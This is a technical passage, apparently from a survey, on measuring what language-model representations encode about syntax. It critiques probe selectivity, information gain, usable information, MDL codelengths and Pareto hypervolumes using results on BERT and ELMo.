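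The baseline is also not so simple, since fastText vectors were trained on large amounts of text. Pimentel and colleagues also tried giving each word type a random static vector and adjusting it while training the probe. BERT had a positive tagging gain over these vectors in every language, from 0.22 bits in Urdu to 0.99 in Tamil.

If the method measured mutual information, the two baselines should have given the same result. Both kinds of static vector identify the word and nothing else, so both hold the same information about its tag. Yet in Tamil the cross-entropy was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with the initially random vectors. The 1.10-bit difference reflects how much easier it is to learn from fastText vectors with only about 6,000 words of training text.

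### How an estimated gain can be negative

The true gain cannot be negative, because the static vector is a function of the contextual one. The estimate can be, because each probe falls short of the true probabilities by its own KL divergence:

estimated gain = true gain − KL(BERT probe) + KL(control probe)

For Turkish, the estimate of −0.13 means that the BERT probe's divergence exceeded the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute negative gains to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, and acknowledge that they have no remedy.

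A positive estimate is no more reliable. Each probe gives a bound on the conditional entropy it estimates, but the difference between two such bounds is not a bound on the true gain. A better probe for BERT would raise the estimated gain and a better one for fastText would lower it, and nobody knows how far either existing probe is from the ideal.

BERT's vectors identify the word, so they hold at least as much information about the tag as the fastText vectors do. For Turkish, the fastText probe gives a lower bound of 3.03 − 0.23 = 2.80 bits for both sets of vectors, whereas the probe on BERT's own vectors gives only 3.03 − 0.36 = 2.67 bits. Oddly, a researcher who wanted the tightest estimate of BERT's information would therefore have to use the fastText vectors instead of BERT's.

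### Zhu and Rudzicz's reply

Zhu and Rudzicz defend the dichotomy that Pimentel and colleagues rejected. They rewrite the probe's cross-entropy as

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(T) depends on neither the representation nor the probe. Cross-entropy can therefore be low because the representation has high mutual information with T, or because the probe has learned the task well and so has a low KL divergence.

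This is correct. Together with the proof about sentences and vectors, it also implies that if two encoders both preserve the whole sentence, and the probe can use all of it, I(T;R) is the same for both. Any difference between their cross-entropies then comes from the KL divergence. Pimentel and colleagues treat that term as estimation error, but it is the only term that varies between such encoders. It depends on how closely a particular probe, with a particular amount of training data, can approach the true probabilities from those vectors.

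Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that selectivity and gain are equivalent. They measure selectivity in cross-entropy, as the control task's cross-entropy minus the linguistic task's, and derive the error that each measure makes as an estimate of information:

- selectivity: KL(p‖q) − KL(p_c‖q_c) + constant
- gain: KL(p‖q) − KL(p_c‖q_c)

The subscript c marks the true and predicted probabilities under the control task in the first line and under the control function in the second. They argue that with ideal randomisation, the two errors differ only by irrelevant terms.

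To test this, they ranked their roughly 10,000 probe configurations by each measure and computed Spearman correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measures compared | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity in accuracy, gain in cross-entropy | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Selectivity in accuracy, selectivity in cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
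| Gain in accuracy, gain in cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because the correlations in the first row are about as large as those in the other two, which they consider strong baselines. But all nine correlations are weak. Even at 0.16, one ranking accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the other. The last two rows suggest that accuracy and cross-entropy rank probes very differently, so similar correlations in the first row don't suggest that selectivity and gain rank them alike. Comparing selectivity with gain, with both measured in cross-entropy, would test the proof directly, but they do not report that correlation.

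The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, so a token's vector would not help predict its control label. But in Hewitt and Liang's control task, the label depends on the word type, which can be identified from the vector. The term KL(p_c‖q_c) therefore matters, because it measures how far the probe falls short of memorising the labels, which selectivity is meant to detect.

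The proof makes a similar assumption about gain, that the control function's output is unrelated to the real tag. The fastText control violates this assumption because it keeps the word's identity, which removes most of the uncertainty about the tag. If both assumptions held, the two measures would agree only because each would reduce to the probe's performance on the real task, shifted by a constant.

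### Selectivity of an ideal probe

Because contextual vectors identify the word, we can work out the selectivity of an ideal probe. Let id(r) be the word type recovered from a vector r, and let C(w) be the control label of word type w.

1. The control label of a token with vector r is C(id(r)).
2. If the word occurred in the training text, an ideal probe knows this label and gives it a probability of 1.
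3. Its control cross-entropy on such words is −log₂ 1 = 0, and its control accuracy is 100 per cent.
4. Its linguistic accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its selectivity on these words is zero at best. It is negative if the real labels contain any ambiguity or annotation error that the vectors cannot resolve.

An ideal probe can have positive selectivity only because of unseen words, and these have little effect in Hewitt and Liang's tagging data. The MLP-2 probe with dropout reached a control accuracy of 94.1 per cent, and an ideal probe would do at least as well. Even if the ideal probe tagged every token correctly, its selectivity could not exceed 5.9 points. Most of the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 points must therefore come from its limited ability to memorise.

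The better the probe, the less a researcher can learn about a representation from selectivity. Mutual information has the same weakness, because it is the same for every encoder that preserves the sentence. An unlimited probe suits questions about language, such as how much a word's context helps determine its part of speech once the word itself is known. For questions about a model's vectors, the probe needs some limit, and the result will depend on which limit the researcher chooses.

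### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the limit part of the definition of information. They start from a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. In probing, this is the probe family. The V-entropy of a label T given a representation R is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

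H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](t)

Here f[r](t) is the probability that predictor f gives to label t after receiving r, and "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value that members of the family reach or come arbitrarily close to. H_V(T) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

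The family must also include functions that ignore the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

In the earlier example, a word is a noun when two features x and y are equal and a verb when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the features and the tag is 1 bit. The best linear probe gives each tag a probability of 0.5, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. For MLPs with two hidden units, it is 1 bit. Now suppose the next layer of the model computes a feature that is 1 when x and y differ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can read the tag from this feature, so the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

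Computation can therefore increase usable information, even though the data-processing inequality rules out any increase in mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted and decrypted texts have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but an ordinary reader can use only the decrypted one. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the inequality, because computation only makes existing information easier to use.

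Xu and colleagues tried to put the frames of short videos of moving digits in order by measuring how well one frame predicts another. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it did not reveal the order. Usable information, measured for a family of image-prediction networks, did reveal the order of frames less than nine steps apart. The layers of a language model are also deterministic functions of the input, so usable information can distinguish between them where mutual information cannot.

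*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) still uses the concept, describing it as a generalisation of Shannon's information that is relative to the observer. But measuring usable information does not by itself remove Hewitt and Liang's worry about memorisation. The definition takes the best probe in the family and sets no limit on training data, so if the family contains probes that have memorised the tag of every word, their success counts as usable information. Large MLPs might then find almost as much usable information in an untrained encoder as in a trained one, so the researcher still has to justify the choice of family.

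In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) limit the training data instead. They concede that the 2020 analysis, of which Pimentel was the first author, did not adequately account for data, and that pretrained representations would be pointless with unlimited data and computation. They measure the information a learner can extract after seeing N labelled examples. This amount starts at zero and, under certain conditions, approaches usable information as N grows, or mutual information if the learner's model family contains the true distribution.

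They trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank, in each of four languages. In English tagging, random static vectors started far behind fastText but slowly approached it, as expected of two baselines that both identify the word. On the smallest datasets for English dependency labelling, BERT and similar models gave negative information, because the probes overfitted their high-dimensional vectors, while fastText gave positive information. In this framework, a negative value is a legitimate result, showing that a learner with so few examples would do better without the vectors. (Codelength also depends on how quickly a probe learns.)

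### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score can hide what the representation adds. Suppose a vector encodes part of speech only where the word's identity leaves it ambiguous, which is exactly the information that static word vectors lack. Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on this vector would do worse than a probe on static vectors, and the difference would be negative.

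Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline vector B joined to the representation R, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. The result is the difference in their performance:

performance on [B; R] − performance on [B; 0]

With cross-entropy as the measure of performance, this estimates the conditional usable information

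I_V(R→T|B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

This measure would equal the gain for an unlimited probe, because R already contains everything in B. The two can differ for a limited probe, since R may contain the word's identity in a form the probe cannot read. A probe that also receives B no longer needs to recover the word from R, which should make negative results like those in Turkish less likely, although overfitting could still cause them.

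Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear probes, using the model's context-free input layer as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse part-of-speech tags for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the baseline gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent difference between the layers therefore came from information that the input layer already provided, though this estimate is rough because the figures are small and rounded to two decimals.

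Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the representation and the property are related, and they deliberately leave researchers to justify it on grounds outside the theory. For example, choosing linear probes, as for the figure of 0.20 bits, tests whether weighted sums of the vector's features can predict the tag. If an MLP gave 0.30 bits for the same layer, both figures could be correct, and the extra 0.10 bits would be information that an MLP can use but a linear probe cannot.

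## Scoring accuracy and complexity together

When researchers restrict a probe in advance, the result depends on how much complexity they allow. Two other approaches score complexity along with accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's complexity and its errors in bits and add them together. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, keep accuracy and complexity separate and plot one against the other.

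### Labels as a message

Suppose a sender has the vectors and labels of a corpus, while a receiver has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same trained probe, each label takes −log₂ p(y|x) bits, where p(y|x) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label y for the vector x. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) traces this link between probability and code length to Kraft's inequality, a theorem by which every probability distribution defines a code that is optimal to within one bit.

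The bits needed to send all the labels add up to the probe's total cross-entropy. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the sender also has to convey what the probe has learned, including any words it has memorised. The codelength is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the shortest codelength.

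For comparison, a uniform code uses log₂ K bits for every label, where K is the number of possible labels. The Penn Treebank's training text has 950,028 tokens and 45 tags, so the uniform code needs about 5.22 million bits. Voita and Titov divide this figure by the codelength and report the result as compression.

### The variational code

The most direct method is to transmit the probe's weights θ and then the labels:

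codelength = cost of θ − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Sending a million weights to many decimal places would be wasteful, because small changes to most of them hardly affect the predictions. The variational code therefore describes each weight by a range of plausible values. Before training, sender and receiver agree on a distribution α over the weights, the prior. Training produces a second distribution β, and the codelength is

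L_var = KL(β‖α) − average over θ drawn from β of Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights. A weight adds no bits if its distribution is still the same as the prior. Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training changes this to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight adds 3.3 bits. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 6.6 bits. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and labels, so it makes a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

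Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removes input features and hidden units that the probe does not need.

### The online code

The online code, or prequential code, never transmits the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's form, its learning algorithm, a random seed, and block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, where n is the number of labels.

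1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Both train a probe on these labels. Because they use the same seed and algorithm, they obtain the same weights.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the labels from t₁ + 1 to t₂.
4. Both train a new probe on all t₂ labels, use it for the next block, and continue until no labels remain.

The codelength is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

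where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov place the first boundary at 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly double the amount each time until they reach 100 per cent, which requires ten training runs. As *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, an exact version would retrain the model after every label.

In a small example, 1,600 tokens each have one of four possible tags, so the uniform code uses 2 bits per label. Probe A's input vectors group words by part of speech, while probe B's mainly distinguish one word from another. After training on all 1,600 labels, both probes reach 95 per cent accuracy on new text.

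| Labels sent | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.60 | 160 |
| 201–400 | 0.40 | 80 | 1.20 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 0.30 | 120 | 0.70 | 280 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.40 | 320 |
| All | | 650 | | 1,200 |

The uniform code would need 3,200 bits, so compression is 4.9 for A and 2.7 for B. Accuracy after full training does not reflect this difference, which comes entirely from how quickly each probe learned.

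The online code also gives an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe the probe itself. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can train the final probe on them without receiving any more bits, so the code has in effect transmitted both the labels and the probe. Suppose the final version of each probe would need 0.20 bits per label, or 320 bits in all, to encode the 1,600 labels. Subtracting this from each probe's codelength leaves 330 bits for probe A and 880 for probe B.

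### Codelengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the default MLP-2. They measured accuracy on the test set and codelength on the training labels. Each cell gives the result for the linguistic task first and the control task second. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free input layer.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational codelength (kbit) | Online codelength (kbit) |
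|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

(The compression figures in the paper imply that a kbit here is 1,024 bits.)

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels need a code 1.6 times as long. Voita and Titov conclude that codelength is correct here and accuracy is not. But accuracy is not really wrong, since we should expect negative selectivity from context-free vectors. Codelength also shows that the random labels were much harder to learn.

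The pruned probes show where some of this complexity lies. Before pruning, the probe had 1,024 input features, 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and about 2.07 million weights. The last column below is calculated from the sizes remaining after pruning.

| ELMo layer | Task | Input features | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linguistic | 406 | 33 | 49 | 17,220 |
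| 0 | Control | 427 | 214 | 137 | 126,861 |
| 1 | Linguistic | 664 | 55 | 35 | 40,020 |
| 1 | Control | 824 | 272 | 260 | 306,548 |
| 2 | Linguistic | 750 | 75 | 41 | 61,170 |
| 2 | Control | 815 | 308 | 481 | 420,813 |

The control probes kept about seven times as many weights as the linguistic ones. The method produced these sizes without the manual tuning for selectivity that Hewitt and Liang needed. But it does not find the smallest adequate probe, since ten hidden units per layer were enough for Hewitt and Liang's tuned MLPs.

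### Stability across settings and seeds

Voita and Titov tested ten settings, combining one or two hidden layers with 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units per layer. The ranges for ELMo's layer 1 were as follows.

| Measure | Linguistic task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 |
| Variational codelength (kbit) | 82–85 | 468–648 |
| Online codelength (kbit) | 87–96 | 477–790 |

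They conclude that codelength is stable and that researchers who use it need not search for a good setting. The linguistic codelength was stable, but linguistic accuracy was just as stable, and the control codelength varied a great deal. It rose as the hidden layers shrank, because a small probe cannot fit the random labels and its many errors add to the codelength. With the online code, encoding the control labels took between 5.4 and 8.8 times as many bits as encoding the real ones, depending on the setting.

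The ordering of the two tasks is much more robust. The control labels had the longer code in every setting and at every layer, but the control task had the higher accuracy on layer 0 in eight of the ten settings.

Codelength also varied less between random seeds. Over five seeds, accuracy did not rank layers 1 and 2 consistently. Layer 1 scored 97.48 per cent to layer 2's 97.31 with one seed, but 97.38 to 97.48 with another. The codelengths of the two layers remained clearly different, probably because codelength uses the probability of every label in a large training set, while accuracy only counts right and wrong answers in a smaller test set. A reliable difference in codelength can help rank layers, but it does not establish which of ELMo's layers is best for syntax.

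### The minimum cost of random labels

The long control codes are weaker evidence for the method than they seem, because random labels cannot have a short code. The labels are independent of the vectors, so the sender must transmit one random draw per word type. With V word types and an entropy of H bits per draw, no lossless code can average fewer than V × H bits. If a training text had 40,000 word types and each draw had 4 bits of entropy, the minimum average length would be 160,000 bits for any probe and any representation.

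Real tags have no such minimum, since they are related to the vectors. Codelength will therefore distinguish the two tasks whenever the corpus has many word types and the vectors make parts of speech reasonably predictable. The control task adds little here, and the linguistic codelength is informative by itself because memorisation already increases it.

On layer 1, the linguistic code is about 87,000 bits long. Under the same assumptions, that is too short to hold an arbitrary tag for every word type, so the probe must have found regularities that cover many words at once. But storing a 4-bit tag for each of the 5,000 most frequent words would take only 20,000 bits, and those words make up most of any English text. A probe with a short code may therefore still have memorised the tags of common words.

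### Trained and untrained encoders

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained input layer but had random weights above it. Here the probes had 256 hidden units and covered seven tasks. The table gives results for four of them, with the trained model before the slash and the random one after.

| Task and ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational codelength (kbit) | Online codelength (kbit) |
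|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging, layer 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrase labelling, layer 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Dependency labelling, layer 1 | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |
| Coreference, layer 1 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

(In the coreference task, the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing.)

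Voita and Titov argue that accuracy fails to reflect differences between the two models and that codelength shows them clearly. Much of this contrast comes from subtracting accuracies but taking ratios of codelengths. In tagging, the error rate almost doubles, from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, while the online codelength rises by 53 per cent and the variational codelength by 31 per cent. In dependency labelling, too, error rates separate the models at least as well as codelengths do. A better argument for codelength is that it varies less between runs.

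The variational and online codes usually agree. An exception is coreference on layer 2, where the variational code is shorter for the random model than for the trained one, which contradicts the paper's statement that random models have longer codes. The online code is shorter and accuracy is higher for the trained model.

### Dependence on the prior and the learning algorithm

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object that a codelength depends on the prior, which a researcher can choose to favour particular probes. In the earlier example, a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 took 3.3 bits to transmit. If the prior's standard deviation were 10 instead of 1, the same weight would take 5.9 bits, although the probe's predictions would be identical. In an extreme case, a prior could give a probability of 1/2 to a probe that had already memorised the tags of the whole vocabulary,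 and transmitting this probe would take one bit.

The online code has no explicit prior, but the learning algorithm plays a similar role. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online codelength depends on this algorithm and includes no separate penalty for the model's complexity. A poor learning rate therefore lengthens the code even if the vectors are easy to use. The estimated number of bits needed to describe the model also depends on the coding scheme. In the experiments of *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), estimates from the online code were typically several times larger than those from requential coding, in which a series of teacher models guides the model during training. Codelengths are therefore comparable only if researchers computed them with the same code, prior and training procedure.

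Compression also depends on the amount of labelled text. Suppose there are 45 possible tags, and a probe takes 50,000 bits to describe plus 0.1 bits for each tag it transmits. For 100,000 tokens, the codelength is 60,000 bits and compression is about 9. For a million tokens, the codelength is 150,000 bits and compression is about 37, even though the probe predicts equally well. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression to compare phonological features across languages with datasets of different sizes. Measuring codelength relative to the uniform code removes the direct effect of the number of labelled examples, but a larger dataset still spreads the bits needed to describe the probe over more examples. Training on equal numbers of tokens would make the comparison fairer.

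Uneven labels also raise compression. If there are two labels and 90 per cent of the examples have the same one, a code that ignores the vectors needs 0.469 bits per label, which gives a compression of 2.1. A code based on label frequencies is therefore a better baseline than a uniform code.

### Recent uses of codelength

Researchers still use codelength, although often on models other than the latest large language models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code because ordinary probes' scores depend heavily on their settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes an MDL probe in its evaluation of methods that explain how language models use the text they receive.

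*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with a control task to study Chronos, a model of time series. It counts a probe as selective if the probe compresses the real labels but needs at least about as many bits for the control labels as the uniform code does. How useful this criterion is depends on the control. In Voita and Titov's experiment, the probes compressed the control labels on layer 1 about elevenfold with the variational code, so none of them would have met the criterion. If every example instead had a uniformly random label, no code could beat the uniform one on average, so even a probe with a large capacity to memorise would pass.

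### The Pareto frontier and its hypervolume

A codelength fixes how accuracy is weighed against complexity, because it counts a bit used to describe the probe the same as a bit used to describe the labels. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues leave this weighting open. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto frontier consists of all such probes. If one representation's frontier is higher at every level of complexity, that representation is better however a researcher weighs the two. If the frontiers cross, which representation is better depends on how much complexity the researcher allows.

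The Pareto hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number, the area under it. Let a(c) be the highest accuracy of any probe with complexity of at most c, and let B be the highest complexity considered. Dividing the area by B gives

hypervolume = (1/B) × area under a(c) from 0 to B

Suppose probes on representation A reach 85 per cent accuracy at a complexity of 20 and never improve. Probes on representation B reach 60 per cent at 20 and 95 per cent at 150. Neither has a usable probe below 20. With an upper limit of 400, the hypervolumes are

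- A: (380 × 0.85) / 400 = 0.81
- B: (130 × 0.60 + 250 × 0.95) / 400 = 0.79

With a limit of 700, the same calculation gives 0.83 for A and 0.86 for B, which reverses the ranking. Raising the limit gives more weight to the most complex probes. The choice of limit matters for any measure of complexity without a natural maximum. *Pareto Probing* uses one such measure, the nuclear norm, and cuts it off at 400 for two tasks and at 700 in its plots for a third. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise researchers to publish the frontiers alongside the hypervolumes, which lets readers see whether the limit decides the result.

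### Rank, nuclear norm and shuffled labels

For linear probes, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix W or by its nuclear norm. Both depend on the matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. Rank counts the singular values that are not zero, and the nuclear norm adds them up. A matrix with singular values 5, 1 and 0 has a rank of 2 and a nuclear norm of 6. To produce probes of different norms, they minimised

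−Σ log p(tᵢ|hᵢ) + λ‖W‖∗

where ‖W‖∗ is the nuclear norm and a larger λ puts more pressure on the probe to be simple. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 50 probes with this penalty and 50 with a limit on rank.

The nuclear norm of a probe depends on the scale of the representation, which is a weakness when comparing representations. If every number in a representation is ten times larger, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so its norm falls by a factor of ten while its rank stays the same. Researchers who use the norm to compare representations should therefore put them on a common scale first.

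Neither measure applies directly to an MLP, which has several matrices with non-linear units between them. For MLPs, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training tokens, trained the probe on the shuffled labels, and measured its complexity by its accuracy on those same tokens. They sampled 50 MLPs for each combination, with up to five hidden layers and 32 to 1,024 units per layer. Accuracy on shuffled labels resembles control accuracy but differs in several ways.

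| | Control accuracy | Shuffled-label complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels belong to | Word types | Individual tokens |
| Text used for scoring | Held-out | Training |
| What the probe has to memorise | One label for each word | A label for each occurrence of a word |
| Use of the result | Subtracted from linguistic accuracy | Plotted against linguistic accuracy |

Random labels for individual tokens work here because the probe is scored on its training data, though they would be useless in a control task.

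The measure still treats static and contextual vectors differently. Every occurrence of "the" has the same static vector, so a tagging probe must give them all the same label and can match only the most common of their shuffled labels. Contextual vectors differ between occurrences, so a large MLP can memorise a separate label for each. The same MLP will therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText, which puts BERT at a disadvantage.

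In another variant, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues shuffled the word order as well as the labels, which removes grammatical patterns that might help a probe memorise. In English dependency parsing, probes memorised much less from the shuffled text.

### One-hot codes and the simplest probes

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues applied these measures to tasks including part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They compared BERT with fastText, random word vectors and one-hot codes. A one-hot code is a list of zeros with a single one at the position assigned to the word, so it contains only the word's identity.

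Among the simplest linear probes, the one-hot codes gave the best accuracy in every language. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call this result nonsensical as a measure of linguistic knowledge, and use it to argue against judging representations by simple probes alone. They explain that a very simple probe can use little besides the word's identity, which a one-hot code provides in the most accessible form. Assigning each word its most frequent tag was correct for 72 to 87 per cent of tokens, depending on the language.

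Their implementation of the codes is another part of the explanation. Each word type started with a random vector, and training adjusted these vectors along with the probe. All other representations stayed fixed. The one-hot probe could therefore store what it learned about each word in that word's vector, but the penalty applied only to the matrix W. Training could make the vectors larger and the matrix smaller without changing any prediction.

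Limiting rank has a similar weakness. A rank-2 probe can assign each tag a direction in a plane, and training can turn each word's vector towards the direction of its most frequent tag. The probe then reproduces the whole lookup from words to tags, so rank and nuclear norm fail to measure most of the memorisation in this case.

The hypervolumes fit this explanation. For Basque tagging, the one-hot codes scored 0.01 below BERT with the nuclear norm, 0.04 below with rank, and 0.14 below with shuffled labels, which do count memorisation. The choice of measure also affected fastText, which had a higher tagging hypervolume than BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish with the nuclear norm, but only in Turkish with rank.

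### Full dependency parsing

In tagging and dependency labelling, small MLPs were about as accurate as large ones, so the frontiers were almost flat and showed little about the trade-off. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being too easy and propose full dependency parsing instead.

As in dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find each word's head. It passes every vector through two MLPs, one for the word's role as a head and one for its role as a dependent, and then scores each pair with a bilinear function. Unlike the parser it is modelled on, the probe has no recurrent network, so all information about context has to come from the vectors. Accuracy is the share of words for which the probe finds the correct head. Complexity was measured by shuffling the heads within each sentence.

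The table gives hypervolumes under the shuffled-label measure, with BERT before the slash and fastText after.

| Language | Part-of-speech tagging | Dependency labelling | Full parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
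| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 in tagging to 0.17 in parsing, and in Finnish from zero to 0.13. One-hot codes score only 0.32 in English parsing. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that contextual representations contain much more usable knowledge of syntax than static ones. In Marathi, however, fastText stays slightly ahead. The Marathi treebank provided only about 3,000 training words in the earlier tagging experiments, which may be too few for a probe to learn to use BERT's vectors.

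The complexity measure is the same in all three columns, so the larger gaps in parsing come mainly from the choice of task. Contextual vectors can improve only slightly on word identity in tagging, whereas finding a head requires information about the rest of the sentence. Parsing is harder, but the problem with the simplest probes remains. One-hot codes again gave the best parsing results when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm and that norm was very small.

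## Comparing layers and models by selectivity

Researchers often use probes to find out which layer of a model, or which of several models, best represents a property. Accuracy alone is a weak guide, because words may be easier for a probe to memorise from one representation than from another. Hewitt and Liang therefore compared ELMo's two contextual layers by selectivity as well. For part-of-speech tagging, probes on layer 1 were slightly more accurate but clearly less selective than probes on layer 2.

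### ELMo's layers and an untrained encoder

Hewitt and Liang trained their default probes on both ELMo layers and on a recurrent network with random weights, which took the trained ELMo model's context-free word vectors as input. Each cell of the table gives linguistic accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order. Hewitt and Liang report linguistic accuracy and selectivity, and control accuracy is the difference between them.

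| Task and probe | Untrained encoder | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 96.3 / 75.7 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 65.2 / 31.4 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.1 / 95.5 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 88.2 / 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 79.9 / 84.2 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 83.0 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 78.3 / 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | 86.5 / 95.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / 93.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 88.1 / 1.4 |

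(The dependency results for layer 1 differ slightly from those in the comparison of probe families, because the paper reports two sets of figures for the same default probes.)

Layer 2 has lower linguistic accuracy than layer 1 in every row. Where layer 2 is more selective, the advantage comes entirely from lower control accuracy. With the linear probe, tagging accuracy is 0.6 points lower on layer 2 than on layer 1 and control accuracy is 6.0 points lower, so selectivity is 5.4 points higher.

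Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective with all probes, but the bilinear probe is an exception. The bilinear probe's linguistic accuracy falls by 5.2 points and its control accuracy by 4.7, so layer 2 is half a point less selective.

Their explanation for the tagging results is that probes use word identity as a feature. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can probably identify words from it more easily. Layer 1's slightly higher accuracy might then reflect easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

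An MLP-1 tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from the untrained encoder than from ELMo's layer 2, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that layer 2 encodes nothing about part of speech. But the probe also memorises words much better from the untrained encoder. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on layer 2 must get their accuracy from properties that emerged during training.

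The MLP gets 88.2 per cent of the random labels right on layer 2, so word identity could account for most of its correct tags, and they don't prove that training added something useful. The dependency results are better evidence that it did. The bilinear probe finds 4.6 points more of the real heads on layer 2 than on the untrained encoder, although its control accuracy is 5.9 points lower.

### The dispute over the better layer

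Low control accuracy does not by itself show that a representation is good. Suppose noise added to layer 1 blurred the differences between individual nouns but not the difference between nouns and verbs. Tagging accuracy might stay at 97.2 per cent while control accuracy fell from 71.2 to 60. Selectivity would rise from 26.0 to 37.2, although the vectors would represent part of speech no better.

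Pimentel and colleagues' general argument against selectivity also applies here. If every contextual vector is unique, as they assume, both ELMo layers have the same mutual information with a word's tag, so neither is better by that measure.

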